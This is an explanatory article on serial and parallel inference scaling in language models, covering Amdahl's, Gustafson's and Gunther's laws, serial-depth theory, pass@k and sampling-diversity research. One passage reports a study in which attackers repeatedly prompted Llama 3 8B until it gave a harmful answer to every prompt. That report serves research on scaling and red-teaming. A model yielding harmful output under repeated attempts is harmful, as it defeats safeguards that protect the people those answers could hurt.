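# How Much Compute Can One Problem Use? Serial and Parallel Inference Scaling and Their Limits

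## What are the two ways to spend more compute on one problem?

Inference scaling means using more computing power while a trained AI model works on a problem, to get a better answer or to get the answer sooner. The extra power can extend one line of reasoning, where each step builds on the ones before it, or run many lines of reasoning at the same time. Developers have relied on both methods since late 2024. Both eventually stop helping, and where they stop affects how much more someone with a hundred thousand chips could get out of a model than someone with a hundred.

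### Tokens, reasoning and inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GovTech Singapore's *Tokens* splits the sentence "She loves ice-cream" into five tokens ("She", "loves", "ice", "-" and "cream"). OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words.

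The model writes one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. Long reasoning is slow because the model can't compute token 501 until it has picked token 500, which is part of the input. The pick also usually involves some chance, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. This is why repeated attempts are worthwhile.

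A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, whether the token is the answer to a hard sum or the word "the". A model that has to answer at once can therefore do very little calculation before answering. If it first writes out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"), it does more calculation in total, and the later steps can use the results of the earlier ones. Models built to do this are called reasoning models. Users often don't see the intermediate text, but they pay for it. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning tokens as output, so a one-line reply may cost far more than its length suggests. The reasoning also takes up room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

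All of this is inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. The developer uses training compute beforehand to set the model's weights, its internal numbers. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that scaling up pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, by a factor of ten makes the model more expensive to run afterwards, even on easy questions, whereas inference compute can vary with the difficulty of the task. A user can spend, say, 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one.

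Based on a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI, Ord equates a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task with roughly a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. That estimate predates reasoning models. For those, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute on three benchmarks in science and mathematics. Both figures describe whole sets of questions, so they don't show how much another tenfold increase will help on one particular problem.

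### One long line or many

Serial scaling, which most papers call "sequential" scaling, means spending more compute on one line of reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones. Parallel scaling means spending more compute on several lines, called branches, that run at the same time.

Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify!*, a survey of the field, write the two down in a way that makes the difference plain. In the parallel case the model produces a set of separate outputs, and a selection rule *V* picks the final answer from them:

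*S* = {*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ},  *s\** = *V*(*S*)

In the serial case each step is the model's response to the step before it, together with some context *c*:

*sq*ₜ = LLM(*sq*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ)

No output in the first formula depends on any other, so all *k* can be generated at once, and only *V* has to run afterward. In the second, step *t* cannot start until step *t* − 1 has finished, however many machines are available.

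When a model generates several answers to a problem, developers usually choose among them in one of two ways, both described in *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025). Best-of-n scores every answer, using a tool such as another model or a dedicated checker, and keeps the highest-scoring one, while majority voting keeps the most common answer. To lengthen a single chain, developers can ask the model to think step by step, replace the marker that would have ended its text with the word "Wait", or train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and tends to make the chains longer on its own.

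Many systems mix serial and parallel compute. A search may open several branches, drop the weak ones and continue from the rest. Teams of agents mix them too. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and acting on the results. A single agent works serially because each step depends on the last. For example, it has to see what its program did before it can fix it. Several agents working on one task form an agent team, and they can share the work in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) contrasts xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, where every instance attempts the same task, with Anthropic's Claude Research, where each agent takes a different subtask. Some tasks are easier to divide than others. Searching a large body of software for security flaws, an example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), divides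 easily because each agent can take its own file.

### The same budget, spent twice

Suppose a laboratory sets aside 100 million tokens for one problem, the equivalent of about 750 books of 100,000 words each. Suppose also that a branch runs at 50 tokens a second. This speed is realistic, since the totals in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) for a run with about 10,000 agents imply about 41 tokens a second per agent.

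| Branches | Tokens in each | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 seconds, about 23 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 seconds |

The bill is about the same in every row, because providers such as OpenAI charge by the token, and a customer who requests several answers to one question pays for the tokens in all of them. The hardware also does a similar amount of work, since 10,000 branches running for 200 seconds use about as many branch-seconds as one branch running for 23 days.

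However, serial tokens take more compute than parallel ones, as Mirtaheri and colleagues note. In the usual design of language model, each new token involves a look back over all the earlier ones, so the number of look-backs grows with the square of the length. A single chain of 100 million tokens with its whole history in view would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ look-backs. The 10,000 short branches need 5 × 10¹¹ in total, ten thousand times fewer. Nobody runs a chain like that. A real run of that length would drop or summarise most of its past as it went, which reduces the compute, but the model may need what it dropped.

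The two approaches cost a similar amount but produce different results. After 200 seconds the laboratory has 10,000 attempts, each with at most about 7,500 words of reasoning. If the solution takes a longer argument, every attempt stops before reaching it.

Mirtaheri and colleagues built a puzzle that isolates this effect. The model gets a scrambled list of all the links in two separate strings of points, each of length *L*. It also gets a starting point at the end of one string and two candidate end points, one on each string, and has to follow the links to find which candidate is on the same string as the start. The team proved that if each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point, *L* − 1 steps always settle the question, while (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer leave the chance of a right answer at exactly one half. A majority vote among 10,000 branches that each stop that early still has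 only a one-half chance of being right. On a second kind of graph, with a fork at every stage, short branches do slightly better than chance, but the number of branches a vote needs grows exponentially with the number of forks.

The proof depends on that simplified picture of what a reasoning step can do. Experiments with real open models agreed with it, but they used puzzles designed to be hard to shorten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a less contrived case, long tasks in which a model has to carry out many steps in a row without a mistake. It took enough extra samples from a model answering without reasoning to match the token count of the same model with reasoning, then chose the answer by a vote among the samples. Reasoning helped a great deal more than voting, which helped only marginally.

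With ordinary mathematics questions, the result can go the other way. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three reasoning models and found that splitting 16,000 tokens among parallel chains gave around 22% more accuracy than spending them all on one repeatedly prolonged chain. Prolonging the single chain past some length could even make it less accurate. The models were small, and prodding a model to continue when it would have stopped is a crude way to make it reason for longer, so the finding may overstate the advantage of parallel chains. Still, the graph puzzle doesn't show that long chains are better in general. Which approach works better depends on whether the problem has a long chain of dependent steps that can't be skipped.

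### What the compute buys

Extra compute can raise the chance of solving a problem, produce the same result sooner, or solve more problems in parallel. The third use is limited mostly by how many chips someone owns. Epoch AI's example is a person who makes 100 copies of themselves to answer 100 emails. This use competes with the other two for the same chips. As Ord points out, if each task takes 100 times the inference compute, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. How much compute one problem can use depends on how far extra compute raises the chance of success or shortens the time to a result.

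Working in parallel can save time when a question splits into parts that don't depend on each other. Epoch AI cites a report that agents in Claude Research cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% by using tools in parallel.

The number of parallel attempts needed to solve a problem depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a few hundred attempts will very probably include a success, but if only one in a million does, it takes millions. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more compute, and that parallel sampling plateaus under any practical budget. The paper concludes that more of the compute has to go into individual answers.

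### From o1 to agent teams

These questions became pressing in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A chart in the announcement showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly with the compute used to answer, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the compute by the same factor. The announcement also reported results from parallel attempts. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition of 15 questions, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when 64 attempts voted, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The 64-way vote helped much less on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.0%.

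*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists this use of computing power among the sources of the past year's gains, which were largest in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Large teams of agents took longer to become practical. The newsletter Understanding AI reports an explanation from Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents confused them. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. During 2026, teams of hundreds and then thousands of agents became practical, and some people at OpenAI began to talk of a new scaling law, which would be a large claim. The newsletter also reports research in which small teams got most of the benefit of large ones at much lower cost.

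### Where the limits lie

A lab that generates 10,000 answers to a problem still needs to know which one is right. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more programs than that and used a selection method to choose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, while OpenAI estimates that 50 chosen at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection method, because the contest's grader did the checking. Few problems outside contests and formal proofs come with such a grader, and Venktesh V and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between scaling with a verifier and scaling without one widens as compute grows.

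Merging the branches' outputs is a separate difficulty. Voting works when answers are numbers that either match or do not, but it helps little when 10,000 branches produce 10,000 different unfinished arguments, some containing a piece the others lack. *Chronos* (2026) identifies combining outputs as a key bottleneck of the parallel method.

A single chain needs no merging, but making it longer can hurt accuracy. A mistake at one step becomes part of the input to every later step, and the model may abandon a correct answer. Once the chain outgrows the context window, the model also has to continue from a shortened record of its work, and the system's designer has to decide what to include in it.

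Speed also limits a single branch. The 23 days in the example come from dividing the budget by 50 tokens a second, and a budget ten times larger would take 230 days. More chips can make one branch run faster, but only up to a point, beyond which spending more doesn't shorten the wait.

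## Why does adding processors stop speeding up a single task?

Supercomputer users ran into this limit long before anyone ran a language model. In a strong-scaling test, they keep the task fixed, add processors and measure how much faster it finishes. If a simulation takes 100 hours on one processor and one hour on 200, the speed-up is 100, and half the machine's capacity is wasted. The speed-up usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens, and sometimes it falls as more processors are added.

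### The part that doesn't divide

The classic explanation comes from Amdahl (1967), where Gene Amdahl argued for single fast processors over machines built from many. He reported that about 40% of the instructions in working programs were "housekeeping", or managing data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. These steps seemed to depend on one another, so extra processors were unlikely to speed them up. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that the overhead alone would limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

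The paper has no equations, but the argument is easy to write as one. Let a task take one unit of time on one processor, and let *s* be the fraction that has to run in sequence. The rest, 1 − *s*, splits evenly among *N* processors and takes (1 − *s*)/*N*. The new running time is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a task takes 1 unit of time on one processor and 1% of it is serial. On 100 processors the speed-up is about 50. On 10,000 processors the serial part still takes 0.01 units and the parallel part takes 0.000099, so the speed-up is 1/0.010099, or about 99. Another 10,000 processors would raise it by about half a percent. The speed-up can never exceed 100, because the serial part takes 0.01 units however many processors are added.

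### Bigger problems instead of faster ones

Twenty years later a group at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, where Amdahl's law seemed to allow a few hundred at most. His explanation was that nobody outside academic research buys a bigger machine to run the same problem. Users refine the grid or add detail until the program again takes as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time fixed and let the problem grow. If *s′* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, a single processor would need *s′* + *N*(1 − *s′*) to do the same work, and the scaled speed-up is

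scaled speed-up = *N* − (*N* − 1)*s′*

With *s′* at 1% and 10,000 processors this gives 9,900, a hundred times Amdahl's figure.

The two laws don't conflict, because they apply to problems of different sizes. Gustafson's programs had serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, which match his measurements only if they are shares of the parallel run. For the program with the 0.8% share, one processor would need about 1,016 times as long to solve the enlarged problem as the parallel run took, and the serial part is less than a thousandth of a percent of that longer time. Using this smaller share as *s* in Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 1,016.

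*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) points out that the work in many scientific calculations grows faster than the problem size. If the work grows with the cube of the problem size, a thousand times as many processors can handle a problem only ten times as large in the same time.

In *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, Gustafson, Montry and Benner of the Sandia group also measured strong scaling, in which the problem stays the same size as processors are added. The machine ran 502 to 637 times as fast as one processor. At 502, more than half its capacity was lost. By Amdahl's formula, that speed-up corresponds to a serial fraction of only 0.1%, including the time processors spend communicating.

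### More atoms, but not more time

Molecular dynamics has a limit that Gustafson's reply leaves out. These programs simulate the motion of every atom in, for example, a protein and the water around it. At each step, the program computes the forces on all the atoms from their positions, then advances the simulation by one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The next step starts from the new positions, so it can't begin until the current one finishes.

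The work within one step of a molecular dynamics simulation divides well among processors. Each processor takes a block of space and mostly needs data from the neighbouring blocks, so ten times as many atoms on ten times as many processors take roughly the same time per step. Extra processors help much less with simulating a longer period, because each step starts from the positions computed in the previous one. Simulating one microsecond at two femtoseconds a step takes 500 million steps, which is almost six days at a millisecond of computing per step. Simulating a millisecond would take about 16 years.

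Adding processors shortens each time step at first. Eventually each processor holds so few atoms that exchanging positions takes longer than computing forces, and the time per step stops falling. Gustafson listed the number of time steps among the things users increase when they get a bigger machine, but extra steps lengthen the serial part of the job.

### Work and serial depth

Amdahl's law divides a task into a serial part and a perfectly divisible part. Most tasks consist of many steps, some of which need the results of others. Course slides from the University of Washington (2022) describe such tasks with two numbers. The work, *T*₁, is the time one processor would need to complete every step. The span, *T*∞, is the time unlimited processors would need, which equals the length of the longest chain of dependent steps (the task's serial depth).

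Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so the work is 1,023. Processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. The serial depth is therefore 10. Using more than 512 processors doesn't reduce it, because no round has more than 512 additions.

The two numbers bound the running time on *P* processors from below. It can't be shorter than *T*₁/*P*, since the work has to get done, or shorter than *T*∞. They also bound it from above, provided no processor sits idle while a step is ready to run:

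max(*T*₁/*P*, *T*∞) ≤ *T*ₚ ≤ *T*₁/*P* + *T*∞

The upper bound holds because at any moment either every processor is busy or every ready step is running. The first case can last for at most *T*₁/*P* in total. The second can last for at most *T*∞, because it shortens the longest remaining chain. The greatest possible speed-up is *T*₁/*T*∞, about 102 for the sum. Adding the numbers one after another has a depth of 1,023 and allows no speed-up, so a better method can reduce the depth.

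### When more processors make it slower

Under the limits described so far, extra processors at worst add no speed. In practice they can slow the work down, because they have to coordinate. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance.

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds a term for this. In his universal scalability law,

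speed-up = *N* / (1 + *σ*(*N* − 1) + *κN*(*N* − 1))

*σ* represents the delay from queueing for something that only one processor can use at a time. If *κ* is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with *σ* as the serial fraction. *κ* represents the delay from keeping processors consistent with one another, for example when several of them update the same database records. That delay grows with the number of pairs of processors, *N*(*N* − 1)/2, and eventually outgrows the other terms. The speed-up peaks at *N* = √((1 − *σ*)/*κ*) and then declines. Gunther compares the *κ* term to Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

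The table compares the three laws at a serial share of 1%, with *κ* set to one millionth in Gunther's law.

| Processors | Amdahl | Gunther | Gustafson (problem grows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 83 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 50 | 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 0.99 | 990,000 |

In Gunther's formula, speed peaks at 995 processors, and a million processors are slightly slower than one. Gunther proves that the formula matches a bound in a queueing model where all the processors request the shared resource at the same moment. Outside that model, it is a curve that engineers fit to measurements. Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability* traces the formula to a 1993 paper by Gunther and says that its use as a statistical fit came much later.

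### Problems that seem to be serial by nature

A bad method can have more depth than the problem requires, as with the sum. Computer scientists have also asked whether some problems have no shallow method at all. They call a problem efficiently solvable, or in the class P, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. They call it efficiently parallel if the number of processors is limited in the same way and the depth grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. The logarithm grows far more slowly than the input. For a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20.

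The standard example of a problem that seems hard to parallelize is the circuit value problem: given a diagram of logic gates and the inputs, find the output of the last gate. Working through the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. Any problem in P can be translated quickly, in parallel, into such a circuit, so a fast parallel method for circuits would give one for everything in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete. Most researchers believe that no fast parallel method exists for them, but nobody has proved it.

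In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI. They claim that reasoning, decision making and modelling changing systems need more serial computation, which extra parallel computation can't replace. A single pass through a language model has a fixed depth, however long the input. A model with 96 layers can read 32,768 tokens in 96 successive steps, one per layer, but writing that many tokens takes 96 steps for each, or 3,145,728 steps. Earlier theorems show that a single pass of a fixed-depth model with limited numerical precision can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Writing out a chain of thought lifts that restriction.

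Assuming, as nearly everyone does, that some problems in P are not efficiently parallel, the paper proves two new theorems. One concerns an artificial game in which a player chooses between two logic circuits and gets a higher reward for finding a deeper gate that outputs 1. Any efficiently parallel way of choosing does arbitrarily badly in some version of the game, because choosing well would solve a problem that is P-complete even to approximate.

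The other theorem is about diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole output over many sequential steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if such a model can reliably solve a problem, even with unlimited refinement steps, a constant-depth circuit can solve it too. The proof starts from an earlier result that the model's output gets close to its target after a number of steps that depends on how complicated the set of possible answers is. If that complexity stays fixed as the problem grows, a fixed number of steps is enough, and a fixed number of constant-depth passes still has constant depth. A majority vote among many copies then removes the randomness.

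The theorem applies only if the underlying network has a fixed depth, training went well, and the answer does not become more complex as the problem grows. It may therefore not cover a diffusion model that writes longer solutions to harder problems. Other teams' measurements fit the claim. For example, image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and a text model scores about the same with 32 steps as with 1,024. These measurements are not a direct test of the claim, because producing a good image may not need much serial depth.

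The paper contains no new experiments. Its evidence on mathematics comes from others' data, which show that longer chains beat majority voting at the same token budget but don't rule out better ways of using parallel branches. Its theoretical argument is that solving a school word problem resembles evaluating a circuit with arithmetic gates, a P-complete problem. But P-completeness describes how the worst cases behave as problems grow without limit, and a school problem has a handful of steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may cover most cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

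### How many short chains one long one is worth

Mirtaheri and colleagues compare depth and width more precisely, using puzzles that ask which point in a graph connects to the start. Under a similar unproven assumption about circuits, they prove that one chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the graph's size can always find the answer, while a majority vote among short chains of fixed length does no better than guessing on large graphs, even if the number of chains also grows as a fixed power of the graph's size.

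Their sharper result is for the graphs with forks. At each stage the solver can take a route of *l* links or one of 2*l*, and can't tell which is shorter without following one. With *d* stages, the shortest way through is *ld* links. One chain that looks up 2.4*ld* points succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−0.02*d*). A chain half as long is still longer than the shortest route, but succeeds with probability at most ½ + e^(−0.03*d*). For 1,000 stages, the long chain fails at most about twice in a billion tries, while the short one's chance of success is less than one part in ten trillion above ½. A majority vote would need more than 10²⁴ short chains to be right two times out of three.

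The theorem applies to solvers that can only explore outward from points they have already reached. Nobody has proved that language models work this way, but the team's experiments on small models suggest that they roughly do. The team trained one model on only the shortest routes and another on complete searches, including wrong turns. On a five-stage puzzle, the search model solved every case with a single chain, while the shortest-route model's single most likely attempt never succeeded. When the team sampled many attempts from the shortest-route model on a three-stage puzzle, it did about as well as a random walker that never revisits a point, which takes the shortest route once in 48 attempts. Each further stage divides the walker's chance by four, so at five stages it is one in 768.

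In this experiment, short chains needed exponentially many attempts even with a checker that could perfectly recognise a valid route. Once chains were long enough, however, adding more of them was a more compute-efficient way to improve results than lengthening them further.

### Where a language model differs from a supercomputer

Some of the comparison carries over directly. Tokens have to wait for earlier tokens, as time steps wait for earlier time steps, and the speed of each one depends on the hardware. Agents that exchange messages also have coordination overhead, and if every agent has to keep up with every other, Gunther's last term applies to them too. Similarly, a research team waiting for a training run can't finish before the run does.

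The comparison wrongly assumes that the method is fixed. On a companion page to their paper, Liu and colleagues describe a ball bouncing in a box. A program could simulate every bounce, but a formula gives the ball's position after ten seconds directly. With five balls, the collisions depend on one another and no such formula is known. But someone who only needs the temperature or pressure of a room full of particles can use the equations of statistical mechanics instead of simulating the collisions. A model that finds such a shortcut reduces the serial depth, which adding chips cannot do.

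Guessing can also replace some of the depth. Several branches can guess the intermediate results of a long argument and check the pieces simultaneously, instead of working through it in order. Mathematicians do something similar when one assumes a lemma and works out its consequences while a colleague tries to prove it. Liu and colleagues note that the number of random guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The growth rate depends on how accurate each guess is. Guessing a whole 100-step chain correctly takes about 10³⁰ attempts on average if each step is a coin flip, and about 38,000 if a trained model guesses each step correctly 90% of the time.

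The largest difference is that luck affects how long a language model's branches take. Amdahl's processors each do a set share of one job, which takes the same time whichever processor does which share. Branches usually attempt the whole problem, and some take a better path than others. Suppose the shortest route to a solution takes one hour of reasoning, and a single branch loses another 99 hours on average to wrong turns, with the same chance of getting free in any given minute. If *N* independent branches start together, the first finishes after 1 + 99/*N* hours on average. The speed-up is 100 / (1 + 99/*N*), which is Amdahl's law with a serial share of 1%, so 10,000 branches again give a factor of 99.

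In this case, though, the serial part is the shortest route that any branch might take. If the branches try different methods, one may find a route that takes half an hour, which would double the maximum speed-up. Branches that come from the same model and make the same mistakes don't have independent chances of success, so the speed-up will be smaller than the formula gives. The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the right answer as soon as the first branch produces it.

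## How much does drawing more answers in parallel help?

Suppose a checker never makes a mistake, so one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is enough. Real checkers make mistakes, but assuming a perfect one gives an upper limit on what parallel sampling could achieve.

### One problem

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

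pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, 100 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. With 300 attempts the chance is 95%. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 attempts give a chance of only 1%.

While *k* is well below 1/*p*, pass@*k* is close to *kp*, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance of success. Pass@*k* reaches about 63% at *k* = 1/*p* and 95% at three times that many attempts. Going from 10% to 95% takes about thirty times more attempts. The value of a thousand times more compute therefore depends heavily on the problem. If *p* is one in 10,000, going from 100 attempts to 100,000 raises the chance of success from 1% to more than 99.9%. If *p* is one in a billion, the same increase raises it from one in ten million to one in 10,000.

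Nobody knows *p* in advance. If 100 attempts all fail, *p* is probably below 3%, but it could be one in a thousand, one in a billion or zero. The failures don't show whether another tenfold increase in attempts is worthwhile.

### A whole benchmark

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem from open models, on tasks that included school mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On the programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On the competition mathematics set MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. Many of the curves fitted a power law in which, once coverage is high, the unsolved share falls roughly as the number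 of attempts raised to a fixed negative power.

That is much slower than the formula for one problem suggests. Bay and Yearick (2026) reanalysed the same logs in *When More Sampling Hurts* and found that a single attempt by Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem had *p* = 27%, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. But even 100 attempts at each solved only 83%.

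Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of *p* across problems. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of problems at each value of *p*. The share still unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all of them:

unsolved share = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ *f*(*p*) d*p*

After *k* attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with *p* well above 1/*k* and almost none of those with *p* well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with *p* below 1/*k*. Ten times as many attempts move that boundary ten times closer to zero, and the gain depends on how many problems the boundary passes. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if *f*(*p*) behaves like *C* *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero, then for large *k*

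unsolved share ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ

where Γ(*b*), the gamma function, is just a constant for a given *b*. They also prove the converse under mild assumptions: a power law for the whole set requires a density of this kind near zero.

The table shows the share of problems still unsolved on three imaginary benchmarks where a single attempt succeeds half the time on average.

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has *p* = 50% | *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1 (*b* = 1) | *p* concentrated near 0 and 1 (*b* = ½) |
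|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 0.56% |

Bay and Yearick calculate that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when *b* is 1, four times when it is ½, and 32 times when it is 0.2. The MATH figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct imply a *b* of about ½, since a hundredfold increase in attempts cut the unsolved share about elevenfold. This estimate is rough because the test had 128 problems and only two remained unsolved at the end.

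Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on MATH problems and on an experiment in which attackers repeatedly prompted models for harmful answers. In both, success on each problem or prompt followed the exponential curve. In the attack experiment, the average success rate against one model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law. Attackers got a harmful answer to every prompt within the budget, so there were no near-impossible prompts to slow the average.

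They suggest two reasons why power laws are so common. Benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to write about a pattern as neat as a power law. A set of real research problems may not have the same spread.

Predicting the result of 10,000 attempts from 100 is therefore risky. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show that a curve can follow one power law early on and a slower one later, when a smaller group of harder problems determines its slope. A line fitted to the early part misses this slowdown. They instead estimate the distribution of *p* and use more of the attempts on the hardest problems, because problems with *p* = 25% and *p* = 75% are both almost certain to be solved at large *k*. Their predictions came closer to the results of 10,000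 real attempts per problem than those of earlier methods.

### Many samples, few ideas

A model's samples often repeat each other. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) measured exact repeats among machine translations and found that parallel samples started with a duplicate rate of about 0.9. Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 MATH problems. For the median problem, the 256 answers were only about as varied as 13 equally common answers would be.

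The lack of variety affects *p* but doesn't make the pass@*k* formula wrong. If a model nearly always tries an approach that fails on a problem, *p* is tiny for that problem. Bay and Yearick found that two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.41 to 0.61 in the logs from Brown and colleagues, but almost all of that correlation comes from some problems being harder than others. When they compared separate runs on the same problem, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. That figure comes from one small model, and independent sampling should produce a correlation close to zero anyway.

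Some of the repetition is avoidable. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) assigns each possible output a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals the output's probability. Ordinary sampling picks random points on the line and returns the outputs they land on. QuasiMoTTo spaces the points evenly so they don't bunch up, then shifts them all by the same random amount so each output keeps its usual probability. If the correct answers occupy a single segment covering 1% of the line, 100 evenly spaced points always hit it, while 100 random points miss it 37% of the time.

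The method needed 25% to 47% fewer samples to reach the same success rate on four kinds of puzzle. The models were small, and their answers were at most 280 tokens long. Li and colleagues say that extending the method to long reasoning would require a way to recognise when two differently worded solutions are the same.

They also prove a limit. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so no sampling method that leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged can do better than

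pass@*k* ≤ min(1, *kp*)

If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance of success, and independent sampling gives almost exactly that. Spacing attempts better helps most when *k* is near 1/*p*. It hardly helps on problems far out of reach, which need a higher *p*.

### Giving each strategy its own share

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, tried to raise *p* by making a model use strategies it would otherwise neglect. They cite earlier findings that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning concentrate a model's answers on a few approaches.

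Their first experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 16 from 10, 10, 4 and 6 as (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. They trained models on about 163,000 worked examples. Some examples used depth-first search, which follows one line of calculation to its end before backing up, and others used breadth-first search, which compares the options at each stage before going further. Both searches had limits on how much they could explore, so some puzzles could be solved by only one of them.

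The trained models could use both methods but, on many puzzles, used the same one in nearly every attempt. Training on equal numbers of examples of each method reduced the imbalance without removing it. Wu and colleagues then trained either a separate model for each method or a single model whose prompt named the method, and gave each method half of the attempts.

With separate models, success at 1,024 attempts was up to 8% higher than with standard training. On a test set of puzzles that only one of the two searches could reliably solve, the gain was up to 20%. Success on a single attempt was about the same or slightly lower. A control that split the training examples at random instead of by method sometimes helped, but never as much.

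A made-up example shows where such gains come from. Suppose method A never solves a certain puzzle and method B solves it in 2% of attempts. A model that picks A 99% of the time has *p* = 0.02%, so 100 attempts give it a 2% chance of solving the puzzle. Splitting the attempts evenly gives B 50 tries and raises the chance to 64%. An even split can also lower the chance, since a model that picked B 99% of the time would have reached 86% without it. With two methods, the loss is never worse than halving the number of attempts, while the gain can be many times larger. The split can exceed the limit that Li and colleagues proved because it changes the model's probabilities.

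Mathematics gave similar results. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on long solutions written by two stronger models, treating each model's style as a separate strategy. On the 2025 AIME, 256 attempts split evenly between the two styles did as well as 1,024 attempts from a model trained on the mixture in the ordinary way. The AIME is short, so this comparison rests on few problems. Ordinary training on the mixture did no better than training on only the better of the two sources. When the training data had no strategy labels, they grouped examples by their effect on the model's weights, which improved results on another mathematics test by up to 10%.

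After reinforcement learning, the models trained this way were equally accurate with one attempt and more accurate with two or more. These models were all small, and the experiments don't show how narrow the range of answers is in the largest current models. But they suggest that part of the apparent limit on parallel compute comes from a flaw in training.

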